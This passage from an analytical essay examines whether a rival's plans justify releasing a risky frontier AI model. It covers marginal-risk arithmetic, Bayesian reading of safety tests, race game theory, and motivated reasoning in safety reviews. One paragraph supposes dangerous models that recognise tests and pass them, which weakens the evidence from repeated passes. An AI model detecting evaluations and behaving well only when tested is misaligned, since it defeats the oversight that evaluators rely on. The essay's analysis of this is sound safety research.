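A commenter on the same LessWrong post worked out an extreme case of overlap. Each developer has an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and a 10 percent chance of having aligned it by then. The first to succeed decides what happens. With two developers, the chance of doom is 86.4 percent, and a third raises it to only 89.28 percent. Each of the three therefore adds less than three percentage points to the risk from the other two.

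### How a rival can raise the risk tolerance

The same formula gives the highest r at which releasing is no worse than holding back. If the developer uses only this comparison to decide, that value is its risk tolerance. If q is 10 percent and the rival is certain to build, the tolerance is 10 percent at full displacement, 5.3 percent at half, 2.7 percent at a quarter, and zero with no displacement.

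So a developer that would normally accept only a 1 percent risk can have a good reason to accept more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains this by comparing the race to AGI with an ordinary business race, in which a company can wait and let its rival make the expensive mistakes. When the mistake is a catastrophe that hits everyone, waiting doesn't protect a developer from it.

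But the developer has learned nothing about its own model from any of this. Suppose r is 8 percent and displacement is one half. If q is 10 percent, the model is too risky to release. If the rival then becomes more reckless and q rises to 20 percent, the tolerance rises to 11.1 percent and the model qualifies for release, even though it hasn't changed and its risk is still 8 percent.

In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, people decide how much risk they will accept before they analyse how much there is. Ziosi and colleagues add that frontier developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how likely it is to cause harm. That makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a company went ahead because it found less risk or because it decided to accept more.

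### What the comparison leaves out

The formula compares releasing now with never releasing, but developers usually have other choices, such as a delay. Suppose displacement is 60 percent. Releasing now gives a total risk of about 9.8 percent, slightly lower than never releasing. If waiting a few months would cut r from 6 percent to 3, the total would fall to about 8.8 percent even if arriving late reduced displacement to 40 percent. So a developer that shows releasing now is safer than never releasing hasn't shown that it is safer than a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In one strategy, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then waits for either the research or its rival to catch up.

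The formula also leaves out benefits, such as new medicines, and what the developer might do later with the money and influence it gains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to discuss both if it relies on comparisons with rivals. They could be large enough to change the answer. Suppose the next generation of models will carry a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and the developer says that releasing now will help it make those models safer. With no displacement, its influence would have to reduce that risk to about 25.5 percent just to offset the extra risk it takes today. This is possible, but it is a big claim for one company to make, and some of the gain might be lost. In Gan's model, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

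Holding back can also change what the rival does. The 2026 forum post *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a public three-month pause would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, and would alarm governments into acting. One commenter replied that a company can pause only once, and that the pause would be very unlikely to spread. If the post is even partly right, the formula overstates the case for releasing. In the main example, if holding back made the rival careful enough to cut q from 10 percent to 8, the break-even displacement would rise from 57 percent to about 79.

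Gan's model suggests that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals could either slow down too or speed up. Each laboratory in the model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. When one of three equal laboratories slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each of them would have anyway. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a slight slowdown has no effect on rivals, while a large one makes them slow down part of the way.

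The formula also leaves out speed. Gan models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. The inputs come from an imagined scenario and the model omits what customers would lose by waiting, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they show how a release that looks harmless beside one rival's model could still do damage by making everyone hurry.

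### What the developer's own tests can show

If a rival's plans are not evidence about r, the developer has to estimate r from evidence about the model. A model is dangerous here if releasing it would cause a catastrophe, so the developer's risk estimate is the chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose this chance starts at 20 percent, and the developer has a test that 95 percent of safe models and 40 percent of dangerous models pass.

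Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. After one test, 80 dangerous models and 760 safe ones have passed. A model that passes therefore has an 80 in 840 chance of being dangerous, or about 9.5 percent. If the tests are independent, each further pass multiplies the odds of danger by 40/95:

| Passes in a row | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
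| 2 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.8% |

A developer with a 10 percent tolerance can release after one pass, and a developer with a 1 percent tolerance needs four. The drawback of the stricter standard is that about 19 percent of safe models would fail at least one of the four tests.

With q at 10 percent and a rival certain to build, full displacement justified a tolerance of 10 percent, which requires one pass. Half displacement justified 5.3 percent, which requires two passes, and quarter displacement justified 2.7 percent, which requires three. The rival therefore changes how many passes the developer needs, but not how much evidence each pass provides.

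Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the tolerance from how bad each mistake would be. A developer should release when the odds that its model is dangerous are no higher than the harm from delaying a safe model divided by the harm from releasing a dangerous one. With a 10 percent tolerance, the developer is treating a dangerous release as nine times as bad as a needless delay. With a 1 percent tolerance, it is treating it as 99 times as bad. A rival can change that ratio, since delay does more harm if people use a worse model in the meantime.

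The developer needs separate evidence for the 40 percent figure. Kaur proposes trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often the test detects it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the result, and that without it nobody can tell how informative a pass is. If 95 percent of dangerous models also passed, the estimate would stay at 20 percent no matter how many times the developer ran the test.

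A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones is more useful than repeating a weaker test. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of attackers can get harmful behaviour out of 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If they fail, the estimated probability that the model is dangerous drops from 20 percent to 2.7 percent, and a second independent failure lowers it to 0.3 percent. It is easy to overcount independent trials, though. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and chooses each based on the last answer, Kaur counts that as one trial.

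Passing repeated tests is weaker evidence of safety if models can detect the tests. Suppose one dangerous model in five recognises and passes every test, while the others pass each test a quarter of the time. Dangerous models still pass a single test 40 percent of the time, so after one pass the chance that the model is dangerous is still 9.5 percent. But after four passes it is 5.9 percent instead of 0.8 percent, and the fourth pass adds nothing to the third. A developer that assumed the tests were independent would wrongly believe it had met a 1 percent standard.

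### Whether "safe" already means "safe enough"

After one pass, a developer with a 10 percent tolerance can announce that it puts its own model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 9.5 percent, expects a rival's model to carry a 10 percent chance, and thinks its release will fully replace the rival's. Many people would be horrified, but they would know which claims to dispute.

If the developer calls the model "safe" instead, it misreports the estimate, because anyone who remembers its old 1 percent standard will think the chance of catastrophe is about a tenth of what it is. Other people also need the estimate for decisions in which the rival may not matter, such as how much a health ministry should spend on preparing for an epidemic. Openly loosening the standard at least leaves the estimate unchanged, whereas a developer that keeps the strict standard on paper is tempted to find a lower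 estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives this incentive as one of the arguments against fixed thresholds.

A defender might object that "safe" never means free of risk. People call a car safe even though it can crash, and international standards bodies defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" (ISO/IEC, 1990). The risk people accept depends on their alternatives. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. By that standard, a model with a 9.5 percent risk could count as safe if the state of the art carries 10 percent.

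The objection is right that safety involves a judgment about what to accept. But most respectable comparisons involve replacing one thing with another. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the difference in risk between an AI system and the process it replaces, because the absolute risk of either is often impossible to know. An office that switches to the new system stops using the old one. But when a developer releases a model, its rival's model usually stays on sale, so people face the risks of both, and "no worse than the rival's" describes only one of them.

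The phrase "given the alternatives" also doesn't specify which alternatives. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If everyone uses the latest models as the baseline, the standard for "safe" loosens with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could then grow exponentially.

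In the same 1990 guide, ISO/IEC cautioned that readers are likely to take "safety", used as an adjective, as a guarantee of no risk, and recommended "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". An AI developer could follow that advice by saying what it is comparing its system with. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) does this for a system that helps officials judge bids for contracts, labelling the conclusion that it does no worse than two human judges a "marginal safety claim". Anthropic has similarly promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk in its risk reports, even where its own marginal contribution is small.

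## How belief in a race can create one

Rivals make their plans partly by watching each other, although the worked example treated the rival's plans as fixed. The loop that Werner described between the United States and China can therefore also form between companies. Suppose company A buys more chips because it expects company B to build a dangerous model. B can see the purchase but can't tell whether A made it reluctantly, so it concludes that A is racing and speeds up. A then sees B speeding up and concludes that it was right to worry, so each company has given the other evidence for the competitor argument by acting on it.

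This can turn a bad argument for release into a good one. In the worked example, no amount of displacement could justify a release when B had only an even chance of building its model. If A's own spending has since made B certain to build, the break-even displacement is 57 percent, which A might be able to reach. By then A is right that B will build, and its only mistake would be to think that B would have built the model anyway.

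Nobody has measured how much of the AI race began this way. B also wants to make money and might have bought the chips anyway. Game theory can at least show when such a loop would matter.

### A race among equally careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 therefore gives up 0.7 points of its score and, if it wins, has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

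Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1. Neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both start at full safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which it values at 0.01. The cut also adds a 1 percent chance of disaster if that team wins, but it expects to win only half the time, so the expected loss is about 0.005. The cut is therefore worth making, and the same is true for the other team. As both keep cutting, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is less likely to work. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where neither can gain by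 changing its safety alone (a Nash equilibrium) and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

The teams gain nothing by cutting safety, because each still wins half the time and the more capable team still wins, just as if both had kept full safety. Neither team is careless by nature, since they have identical preferences, yet each could see the other cutting corners and reasonably call it careless. So when a developer cites a rival's poor safety record as its reason for racing, the race may have helped produce that record.

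With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time. Its own cuts are then less likely to be the ones that matter, and safety falls to 0.2. Putting other values into the formulas in the paper gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
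| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always helps, because a team gives up less by letting a rival win. Knowledge makes things worse than complete ignorance in every row. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), finds that knowledge can make things better or worse, since rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart and more when they discover that they are close.

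Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. But in Polborn's earlier model (2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more reduces the recklessness. All the players in that model end up equally active, even if some want the prize more than others, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. If that is right, a careful company that joins a race may not stay more careful than its rivals for long.

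The percentages in the table depend on how much a team gains by skimping on safety compared with being skilled, which nobody knows for AI, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the two uninformed teams with full enmity wouldn't skimp on safety at all. The model also makes racing more likely by assuming that no team can decline to build and that no team considers a disaster worse than the victory of a rival it hates.

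### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If disaster can be much worse than losing, the race may be a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and to hunt rabbits if the other won't. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

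*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple way to tell which game two developers are in. Suppose a developer values winning with an AI it can control at 10, losing to a rival's controlled AI at −10, and a catastrophe at −90. If neither side builds, nothing changes, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Which game they are in then depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI.

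If that chance is 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5. The developer's payoffs are:

| 5 percent chance of losing control | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −14 |
| Developer races | 5 | −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better in both columns, although both sides would prefer that neither raced. If the chance is 20 percent, the payoffs become:

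| 20 percent chance of losing control | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −26 |
| Developer races | −10 | −18 |

This is a stag hunt. The developer should still race if its rival does, but if the rival holds back, racing means taking a 20 percent chance of catastrophe for a prize that isn't worth the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were below 10 percent, the same values would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that underestimates the danger of its own AI can therefore sincerely believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it isn't.

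In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer should race whatever it expects its rival to do, but in the stag hunt its best choice depends on that expectation. With the payoffs in the second table, a developer should hold back as long as it puts the chance of its rival racing below about 56 percent. If two developers each put that chance at 50 percent, both hold back. If each puts it at 60 percent, both race and confirm each other's fears, although only their beliefs about each other are different.

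A rival's carelessness also changes the payoffs. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its own AI, but that its rival has a 30 percent chance. Letting the rival win is now worse, so the developer should race if it thinks the chance of the rival racing is above 45 percent, rather than 56. But if it expects the rival to hold back, it should still hold back too, even though the rival is more careless.

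The companies are racing, but both games can end with everyone racing, so this doesn't show which one they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace compares the situation to chess champions playing aggressively when there is no tournament, to show that people can race even if going fast isn't good for them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is because, as Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

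The strongest objection is that some developers may value winning very highly. A commenter on the forum post noted that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might think winning is as good as doom is bad. For that person, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of losing control reaches 50 percent. Valuing winning that highly seems strange for a government, but it may not be for a company's founder. The Time essay similarly argues that whether Meta beats Microsoft matters little to most people but a lot to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. So a developer may be right that it is in a prisoner's dilemma even though the public would prefer that nobody raced.

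Two rivals can also have different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two countries that either pause or race. The paper treats pausing as fully safe and racing as carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If neither country is far ahead and they don't fear catastrophe enough, both race. If they fear it a great deal, both pause. Between these extremes, the result can be a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In the latter case, the leader's belief about the laggard is correct and didn't cause the race, so building trust wouldn't be enough without also changing the laggard's incentives.

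### What makes restraint stable

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what would keep companies from racing to the bottom on safety. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps up an acceptable investment in safety, though the companies can still compete on everything else.

A company should cooperate if it expects to do better that way, given how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate. Five things make this more likely:

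- it has more confidence that the others will cooperate
- it gains more if everyone cooperates
- it loses less if it cooperates and the others don't
- it gains less by exploiting the others' restraint
- it loses more if nobody cooperates

The third is especially relevant to the competitor argument. In the 20 percent table, a developer that holds back alone gets −26. If inspectors could warn it early that its rival was cheating, and this raised the payoff to −22, it should hold back even if it put the chance of its rival racing as high as 71 percent. Inspection can therefore help without making the companies trust each other more.

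Trust and distrust between companies can also reinforce themselves. Askell and colleagues argue that when one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that a visible loss of trust has the opposite effect. They add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to act that way. They cite the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a careful rival as one example of a helpful commitment. OpenAI's 2026 principles omit that promise, which gives rivals one less reason to expect restraint.

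They also argue that drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. An industry can do some of this itself. American nuclear operators have their own inspection body, which people generally rate above a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with sanctions. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain that needs no outside enforcer, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. That might deal with the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model.

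All of this assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers often do better. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release too early but can also make them wait for a rival to experiment first. If coming second is only a small disadvantage, the competitor argument is much less urgent.

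### People playing at an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 338 of them from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made after the first round.

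In each round, the two players simultaneously chose to develop either safely, which moved them forward one step, or unsafely, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit if both developed safely and 2 if both developed unsafely. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

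The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk. For players who make the same choice in every round, the expected earnings are:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both always Unsafe |
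|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a 10 percent maximum, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. The other two rows are stag hunts, and at 90 percent a player should choose Safe unless almost certain that the rival will choose Unsafe. Real players can also vary their choices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Someone who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe, at little risk.

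Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. Participants' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe either. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 67 of its 97 members were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 percent group, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between 64 and 56 percent is due to risk.

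The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 to 70 percent. This fits the idea that each side's racing gives the other a reason to race, but some pairs may also have contained two reckless people. In a regression of the kind the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

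The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move someone from 50 percent to 57. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out what players had done in the first round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. Averaged over all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Theory also predicts that only some laggards will take risks. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard cuts corners before catching up only if its rivals are very hostile and it isn't far behind.

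An experiment with online volunteers or students can show that ordinary people respond to a rival's risky move even when they have little at stake and no investors to please. It can also test whether a rule change, such as letting players talk first, makes them more careful. But it can't show how often a company would cut corners. A frontier developer has far more money at stake, which may make it bolder, but it also has lawyers, safety staff and a reputation to protect. Unlike these players, it can lobby for a law or call its rival's chief executive.

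This experiment also had no participants who played without a rival, so it can't show how much competition added to risk-taking. Players had a reason to choose Unsafe even without a rival, because it paid more in every round. More importantly, players could harm only themselves, so none of them could claim, as AI developers do, that they were racing to protect everyone from a careless winner. To test that claim, researchers would have to design the game so that the loser is also harmed when the winner's technology fails.

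## How a wanted conclusion lowers the demand for evidence

People at a company racing a rival have a strong reason to hope their new model is safe, but hope alone won't make them believe it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments and concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted a different answer.

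In one study Kunda describes, experimenters led some people to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others to believe that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts saw themselves as more extraverted if they had heard that extraversion was better, but the extraverts still saw themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In a 1959 experiment, people who had agreed to describe a boring task as very enjoyable later rated it only 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. In both cases the motive shifted people's opinions without overturning them.

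*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous. Much of the evidence about AI safety is ambiguous, since nobody can try every prompt. If safety staff watched a model guide a tester through making a nerve agent, they would probably admit that the model was dangerous, however much they wanted to release it, but the evidence is seldom that clear.

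### "Can I believe this?" and "must I believe this?"

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on how much evidence people want before they accept good and bad news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of two of the experiments.

In one experiment, volunteers believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same thing. The volunteers hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result.

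There is an innocent explanation for this, which is that most people expect to be healthy and it makes sense to double-check a surprising result. Hutmacher and colleagues say the same problem affects much of the research, because people's wishes and their existing beliefs usually agree. They describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study. Both their beliefs and their wishes biased the ratings.

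In the other experiment Gilbert describes, volunteers judged a student's intelligence from information on cards, which they turned over one at a time. The information was damning, and they could stop as soon as they were sure. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going, looking for something good to say.

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they would like to be true and "Must I believe this?" about claims they would like to be false. Because almost any claim has some evidence for it and almost all evidence has some flaw, they can usually find a reason to accept the claims they like and reject the ones they don't.

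The question people ask also affects which evidence they look for. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then tested a claim that everyone with high lability in a certain study had died early. For other students, the claim was about people with low lability. They saw four cards, each standing for one person in that study, with lability on one side and an early or late death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and students could turn over two.

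To test whether everyone with low lability died early, a student should turn over the cards marked "low" and "late death". The second card matters because finding "low" on its other side would disprove the claim, but most people overlook it. Only 2 of 20 students chose the right pair when the claim was about the other group, compared with 11 of 24 when it implied that they themselves might die early. The sample was small, but a second study, using an offensive stereotype instead of early death, had a similar result. Wanting the claim to be false improved students' performance, though Dawson and colleagues note that paying people to get this kind of puzzle right doesn't help much.

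### The cost of each mistake

Other researchers have explained how people can demand less evidence for a welcome belief without trying to fool themselves. The psychologist James Friedrich argued in 1993 that people test their beliefs mainly to avoid the mistake that would hurt them most, rather than to find the truth. Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman added in 1996 that people stop looking for evidence once they are confident enough. How confident they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the effort of looking further.

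Trope and Liberman distinguish the confidence people need to accept a belief from the confidence they need to reject it. If wrongly rejecting a belief seems much worse than wrongly accepting it, people need only a little favourable evidence to accept it but a lot of unfavourable evidence to reject it.

The philosopher Alfred Mele built his account of self-deception on this work. One of his examples is a CIA agent accused of treason. The agent's parents and colleagues may have the same evidence, but his parents most want to avoid believing he is guilty when he is innocent, while his colleagues most want to avoid trusting a traitor. His parents will therefore need more evidence than his colleagues before they believe he is guilty. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive themselves or others.

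Mele uses the same idea to explain why people sometimes believe things they wish were false. A jealous husband may conclude on weak evidence that his wife is having an affair, because he would find it worse to trust her wrongly than to suspect her wrongly. So this account doesn't predict that developers will always be too optimistic. After a humiliating failure, the staff of an AI company might be too ready to think that their next model is dangerous.

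On this account, developers' caution depends on how bad each mistake feels to them, which may not match the harm it would do. Judged by harm alone, frontier developers should be extremely careful, because wrongly releasing a dangerous model could kill many people, while wrongly holding back a safe one mostly loses money. But the people deciding will notice a lost customer within weeks, whereas a catastrophe is uncertain and hard to imagine. The competitor argument also gives them a moral reason not to delay, because if a careless rival will fill the gap, holding back a safe model might lead to deaths too.

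In the worked release decision, a developer that thought a dangerous release was 99 times as bad as a needless delay needed four passes, while one that thought it was nine times as bad needed one. If worry about a rival made delay feel 11 times as bad as before, a safety team could go from requiring four passes to requiring one.

That may be a reasonable change in risk tolerance, provided the team remembers that the model still has a 9.5 percent chance of being dangerous. But on the error-cost account, people use the threshold to decide what to believe as well as what to do. Once they have enough evidence to stop testing, they consider the model safe. The team's risk estimate has then fallen because of a rival's plans, which are not evidence about the model, and the team may sincerely report that its tests found the model safe.

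### Denial that spreads, and harm that stops feeling wrong

One person's wishful thinking might not matter much if colleagues corrected it. Bénabou (2013) used an economic model in *Groupthink* to work out when they would share it instead. People in the model feel better or worse now depending on what they expect later, so they have a reason to ignore or forget bad news, even though they then make worse decisions.

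A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can spread. An engineer notices a warning sign. Facing it would let the engineer avoid a loss of 1, but would also bring dread, which is as bad as a loss of 0.4 for every unit of loss still to come. If colleagues face the problem too, the remaining loss is 2 and the dread amounts to 0.8, so the engineer is better off facing it. If colleagues ignore the problem and press on, the remaining loss is 5 and the dread amounts to 2, so the engineer is better off not thinking about it.

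Bénabou found that denial is contagious when it harms other people, because it makes the truth harder for them to face. Denial that benefits others is self-limiting, because it makes the truth easier for them to face. In a hierarchy, both realism and denial spread down from the leaders. Denial might also spread between rival AI companies in this way, although Bénabou wasn't writing about them. An engineer who is sure that a rival will build something dangerous regardless faces a grimmer future, and so has more reason to avoid thinking about it.

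The evidence for collective denial comes mostly from disasters. Bénabou quotes the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia and blamed it partly on NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking". But investigators seldom study an organization that ignored the warning signs and got lucky, or one whose optimism was justified. Bénabou also distinguishes harmful groupthink from morale, which can help a group succeed.

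Clever staff may not be much protection against this bias. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe research in which people who scored highest on numeracy and reflective thinking were less likely than others to explain away evidence on neutral questions, but more likely to do so on politically charged ones such as gun control. Hutmacher and colleagues report mixed results, with some studies finding that open-minded thinking and scientific reasoning skills reduce the bias.

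The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without condemning themselves for it, which he called moral disengagement. Most people avoid doing what they think is wrong partly because they would feel guilty. Bandura argued that they can switch off this guilt by giving the act a worthy purpose or a milder name, comparing it with something worse, holding other people responsible, playing down the damage, or blaming or dehumanizing the victims.

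Someone who uses the competitor argument can combine several forms of moral disengagement. They can tell themselves that releasing the model protects the public, that the rival's model would be worse, and that the rival is to blame for the hurry. A person could believe all this, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still feel no guilt. Moral disengagement therefore doesn't require a low risk estimate, although one form of it, playing down the damage, would produce one. The theory's weakness is that a good justification can look just like a bad one. A surgeon can also justify cutting a patient open by pointing to a worthy purpose and a worse alternative.

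### Where the bias could enter a safety review

A team's wishes can influence a review before testing begins, because somebody has to choose the tests. Bénabou and Tirole use the term "strategic ignorance" for avoiding information that may be bad news. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. A safety team might similarly decide not to test whether retraining can remove its model's refusals, because it thinks no real attacker would bother. That decision could be a sensible use of limited time, or the team may be avoiding a test it expects the model to fail.

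The card experiment suggests a check that testers could easily miss. If the claim is that the model refuses every dangerous request, testers will naturally send it dangerous requests and see whether it refuses. They should also search the requests it answered for dangerous ones in disguise. The answered requests correspond to the "late death" card, which people tend to overlook unless they want the claim to be false. A company could therefore let someone who would be pleased to find a problem choose the tests.

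A wanted conclusion can also affect when a team stops testing. In the worked release decision, one pass lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. Suppose the model fails first, and the team finds something wrong with the test, runs it again and gets a pass. A team that counts only the pass will still put the chance at 9.5 percent. If the failure was genuine and the two runs were independent, the chance is about 56 percent, because dangerous models fail the test 12 times as often as safe ones.

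Tests go wrong, and engineers often change a model after it fails, so repeating a test can be reasonable. The bias lies in looking for faults in the test only after a failure. A team that checked its passes just as carefully would find some that it shouldn't count either.

Then someone has to interpret the results. Suppose a model helps a novice complete six of the ten steps in a dangerous procedure. A reviewer who wants to release the model may point out that the novice still couldn't finish, while one who doesn't may reply that the previous model helped with only three steps. Both are right, and a rule about what counts as dangerous would settle the matter only if the team had written it before seeing the result.

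Kunda's review suggests that timing matters for oversight too. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people made fewer errors if they knew they would have to justify their judgments, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. So a board that waits until the tests are over to ask hard questions may be too late. But the participants had no stake in the answer, and people who want a particular answer may be harder to help.

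The bias can also affect how a team describes its rivals. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of voters who judge a politician they dislike by how politicians should behave, and one they like by how other politicians actually behave. A developer can do the same by comparing its own safeguards with the worst on the market and a rival's with an ideal. It knows much less about the rival's model than about its own, which makes it easier to exaggerate how risky that model is and how soon it will be released.

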